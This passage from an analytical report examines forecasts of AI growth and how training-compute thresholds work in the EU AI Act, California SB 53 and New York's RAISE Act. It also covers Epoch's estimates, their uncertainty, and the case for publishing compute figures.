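The forecast was accurate over one year. The analysis started from 2,300 employees in September 2025, and growth of 2.4x a year gave about 5,500 a year later. Anthropic reported about 5,300. But Anthropic's growth of 170% means it had only about 2,000 employees in 2025, so the starting figure was too high and the growth rate was too low, and these errors partly cancelled out. The forecast would have become less accurate each year, even if Anthropic's growth hadn't slowed.

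Good short-term results also can't reveal a distant limit. Many growing quantities follow an S-curve, along which growth slows as the quantity N approaches a ceiling K:

growth rate at size N = initial growth rate × (1 − N/K)

This formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so 3x a year is entered as ln 3, or 1.10. A company whose headcount starts out growing 3x a year and levels off at 50,000 would still be growing 2.7x a year when it had 5,300 employees. Anthropic's recorded growth is also 2.7x a year. The existing estimates range from 2.4x to 3x, so staff data can't distinguish a company that will level off at 50,000 employees from one with no ceiling.

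Revenue has a similar ceiling. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue keeps growing 3x a year, it will match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They use this to show that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have transformed the economy, and don't regard it as a reasonable forecast. A forecaster who considers such a transformation unlikely should expect the growth rate to fall, even though there is no clear sign of that in the data yet.

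### Do inputs predict capability?

All these forecasts assume that more money and compute will make AI more capable. *AI in 2030* gives the main argument for this assumption. General-purpose methods that can use more compute have produced most of the field's progress. Better algorithms matter largely because they let developers use more compute productively, and researchers need compute to find them. Developers also have enough training data for several more years, partly because models can generate more of it. Once AI starts to improve at a task as compute grows, more compute tends to bring predictable gains.

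Some models don't fit the argument. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train, and most leading models up to September 2025 had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Defenders can reply that the final training run is the wrong input to measure. OpenAI's total computing power rose more than fourfold in 2025, and its researchers used much of it for experiments that could improve later models. This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, since outsiders have good figures on research computing only for OpenAI.

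Reasoning models are a harder case because reinforcement learning brought sudden gains on several benchmarks that the earlier trend in pretraining compute wouldn't have predicted. Epoch responds that many researchers had expected such a method, that it worked only once models were large enough, and that its results also improve with more compute. It concedes that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict. Compute may have been necessary for reasoning models, but even perfect compute data wouldn't have let a forecaster predict when they would appear.

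Developers with very different resources can also reach similar results. Epoch found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Two Chinese developers of open-weight models spent far less than Anthropic in 2025: Z.ai spent roughly one-sixteenth as much, and MiniMax roughly one-twenty-third. If capability depended on compute alone and leading developers' compute grew 5x a year, a company with a sixteenth of their compute would be about 21 months behind them.

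This comparison is rough, because total spending isn't training compute and other companies may have built the best open models. Followers also have the advantage of being able to copy published methods and learn from the leaders' models. A small gap between leaders and followers could therefore exist even if compute determines how fast the frontier advances. But a small gap makes it much harder to justify using one company's compute to predict how capable its own models will be.

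AI might also get better at a benchmark without becoming equally useful in real work, either because the benchmark leaves out the hardest parts of a job or because developers have tuned their models to it. Epoch argues that past benchmarks had the same flaws, yet AI still improved at the related work as it solved those benchmarks. Epoch treats its forecasts as a minimum and says AI will probably keep improving at tasks where it is already improving. It doesn't try to predict when AI will reach general intelligence, because nobody knows how much compute that would need or whether it would require new algorithms.

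The disagreement is about how much of the progress would continue without growth in compute. Past data can't easily show this, because compute and algorithms both improved steadily over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test. If models kept improving at their old pace, there would be much stronger evidence that algorithms drive progress independently of compute. But researchers could run that test only if developers disclosed how much compute they had used.

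## Compute thresholds in law and official reports

Developers that offer the largest AI models in the European Union must tell the European Commission how much compute they used to train them. California and New York also use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, but neither law expressly requires developers to report the figure.

Lawmakers chose training compute for much the same reasons as forecasters did. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list four advantages. Training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before release, and outsiders can in principle verify it. It also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly affects well-funded developers.

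| Rule | Training compute | Other condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Non-binding guidance since July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | – | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations | – | Revoked in January 2025 |
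| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the stricter duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the stricter duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The European thresholds

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law classifies such a model as posing a systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

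A developer can dispute the presumption, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it must provide the evidence, such as benchmark results, and fulfil its duties while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its own safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3% of Grok 4's estimated total, might therefore have a good case.

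Developers have to estimate their total compute before starting the main pretraining run. If they expect to cross 10²⁵ FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how they calculated it. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to do so.

The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission based it on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The model that used the least compute had 3.8 billion parameters, while one with only 600 million was above the threshold because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text. The threshold is only a guide, so a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech isn't general-purpose,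 even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for models they released in the EU before 2 August 2025. This extension applies to Grok 4 and to any of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list that were available in Europe.

### What counts as training

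The Commission accepts both formulas that Epoch uses for training compute and, like Epoch, ignores the number format. Developers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Which operations they include can change the result by much more than that.

| Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold | Doesn't need to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computing that directly changes the model | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
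| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| – | Training separate models that score the model's answers |
| – | Safety tests and other evaluations |

Under these rules, if a developer uses a large model to write private training text for a smaller one, the compute used to write the text counts towards the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the large model does not. Epoch's database doesn't specify how to count compute in this case.

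The legal total can therefore be well above a public estimate. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length during reinforcement learning and is trained on only one. Training on that answer takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and writing the answers takes 2 FLOP for each of the ten, or 20 in total. If the Commission treats the answers as synthetic data, the legal total for this phase includes 26 FLOP for every 6 FLOP in an estimate based on Epoch's usual rule.

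According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model as large as Grok 4, a third of the actual compute would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the fallback limit. Other companies can therefore face a stricter limit when the original developer keeps its training compute secret.

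### The American threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that much compute at the time. The order also required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. These reports would have given the government figures for the largest machines in the GPU Clusters dataset. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

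Californian lawmakers used the same two numbers in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which would also have required a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. (A legislative committee later described the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second". A machine that fast would need about 100 billion H100s, 5,000 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.)

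California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped the cost test. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law gives no error margin and doesn't explain how to count synthetic data. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish its safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

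The choice of revenue measure could have mattered for Anthropic. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, the company's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have put it below the $500 million limit, but it would have appeared to be above it based on press reports of its run rate, which was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Its 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion puts it well above the limit for 2026. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai probably had revenue far below $500 million in 2025, so they would have avoided the stricter duties even with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

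New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

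The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions as California's law but is stricter in some ways. For example, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement doesn't have to include training compute, but the state office that runs the scheme can require further information, so it could ask for the figure.

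### What the databases contributed

The best-documented link between Epoch and these rules is the study by Erben and colleagues. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, is one of its four authors. The study came out of a pool of 15 outside experts who advised the European Commission between September 2024 and June 2025. Sevilla therefore helped to advise the Commission on how to apply the threshold, and the Commission acknowledges the pool's input in its guidelines.

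He and his co-authors can't have influenced the choice of 10²⁵ through this study, because the AI Act had entered into force a month before the pool started work. It is hard to say how much of their advice the Commission took. Both documents count computing that directly changes the model and describe the same two estimation methods, but these were already standard. The Commission's annex on training compute cites a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the parameter formula and doesn't mention Epoch. The study carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

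Legal thresholds have also influenced forecasting. Epoch AI gives the AI Act's threshold as one reason it is useful to forecast how many models will exceed a given amount of compute.

*SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, uses projections of training compute to explain why the law is needed. It projects that some models will use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. It cites the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which nearly 100 experts helped write. The 2030 figure is close to Epoch's estimate of 9,500 times GPT-4's compute, so it may come from Epoch. But Epoch found only that a training run of that size would likely be feasible, while the committee wrote that compute was "set to grow" that much.

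No known training run has reached the level projected for 2026, a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which would be 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about a quarter of that.

The Stanford AI Index's work with Epoch shows that researchers use Epoch's data. Neither that work nor websites that mention a legal threshold alongside Epoch's figures show that lawmakers used the data.

### How many models are above the thresholds

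By June 2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To find those from lesser-known developers, it looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to be above the threshold. This method would miss a model that performed badly despite being trained with enough compute to exceed the legal threshold.

Many more models exceed 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by late 2024. Another 94 probably exceeded the threshold. About 90% of those 221 models were language models. The earliest ones played games, so they wouldn't count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

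In 2025, Epoch projected how many models would exceed each threshold. It concluded that regulators would have to either deal with many models or keep raising the thresholds.

The number of models above 10²³ can be used to roughly project the numbers above higher thresholds. If all developers increase their compute 5x a year, it grows 100-fold in 2.9 years, so the number of models above 10²⁵ should follow the number above 10²³ with that delay. There were 32 models above 10²³ by the end of 2022, which implies 32 above 10²⁵ by November 2025. Epoch had already found 33 by June. The table extends this calculation and shows how much it depends on the growth rate.

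| Growth in compute per year | 127 models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | February 2028 | February 2027 |
| 5x | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| 6x | May 2027 | September 2026 |

This calculation assumes that smaller developers keep pace with the largest ones, and it counts only the models that Epoch finds. Its estimate for 10²⁶ may be too high, because the size of the largest known training run hasn't increased since July 2025. Outsiders can't check this without figures for the newest models.

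### An estimate on both sides of the threshold

Even an Epoch estimate may not show whether a model is above a threshold. Suppose Epoch estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold. The table shows the 90% interval around that estimate for each of Epoch's confidence labels. The probabilities are based on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

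| Label | 90% interval | Chance of being above 10²⁵ | Chance of being above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3x) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 1% |
| Likely (10x) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 69% | 13% |
| Speculative (31x) | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 63% | 22% |

If a developer reported the same figure to the Commission with an error of at most 30%, the true value would be between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

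An outsider can be 95% sure that a model's training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP only if Epoch's estimate is at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when rated Confident, 10²⁶ when rated Likely, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ when rated Speculative. The estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above all three minimums. Most models on Epoch's list are much closer to the 10²⁵ threshold.

Public estimates can be too imprecise to show whether a model exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, covers almost the whole gap between the two thresholds. Epoch listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the American threshold, but it probably took about 2 × 10²⁶, so a researcher who relied on the list would probably put it in the wrong category.

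### Confidential reports and the case for publishing

Developers send their notifications to the Commission through a confidential online system. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for business secrets. Researchers can infer from such a list that a model was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not how much more, so the list can't replace the missing figures in Epoch's database.

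In California and New York, developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. They don't have to publish how much compute they used, and they can remove trade secrets from the reports they publish. If a company never files a report, outsiders can't easily tell whether it should have. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify them.

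Mandatory publication would fill the largest gaps in the public data. SB 53's findings support standard rules, since they describe developers' voluntary disclosures as inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Published figures must also be accurate to be useful, and Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to check them, such as comparing the results of the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. The two methods' estimates differed by only 9% for Llama 2 70B, so a much larger difference would be a reason to check further.

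Training runs that a developer doesn't declare at all are much harder to find. At 40% utilization, the roughly 900,000 H100e that OpenAI had for research and development at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours and 10²⁶ in just over three days. Satellite images can't show what a company did with its chips on a particular day.

Developers can object that training compute is a trade secret. The total reveals less than the parameter and token counts would, because a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes the same 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as one with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion. Competitors could still use the total to estimate what the model cost and how efficient the developer's methods are. Regulators could publish the figure after a delay, or give only a range such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A range would be enough to classify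 most models but too coarse to measure growth in training compute.

Publishing the compute total wouldn't help anyone steal a model, so security is a weaker reason to withhold it than to withhold some of the supporting evidence, such as which clusters a developer used and when.

A more basic objection is that compute is a poor measure of risk. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues warn that the link has weakened as developers use more compute when models answer and train models on text written by other models. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the systemic-risk threshold.

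For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators could then examine directly, rather than to mark a fixed level of capability. The objection therefore applies more to using compute as the only test of risk than to publishing compute figures. Researchers also need those figures to measure how much the link between compute and capability has weakened.

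To keep identifying only the most advanced models, regulators would have to raise the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow. If 10²⁵ FLOP was the right level in March 2023, when GPT-4 was the only known model above it, the equivalent three years later would be 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming growth of 5x a year. At 3.2x a year, the growth rate of the largest known run from GPT-3 to September 2026, it would be 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 would be above the lower threshold, but no known model would be above the higher one.
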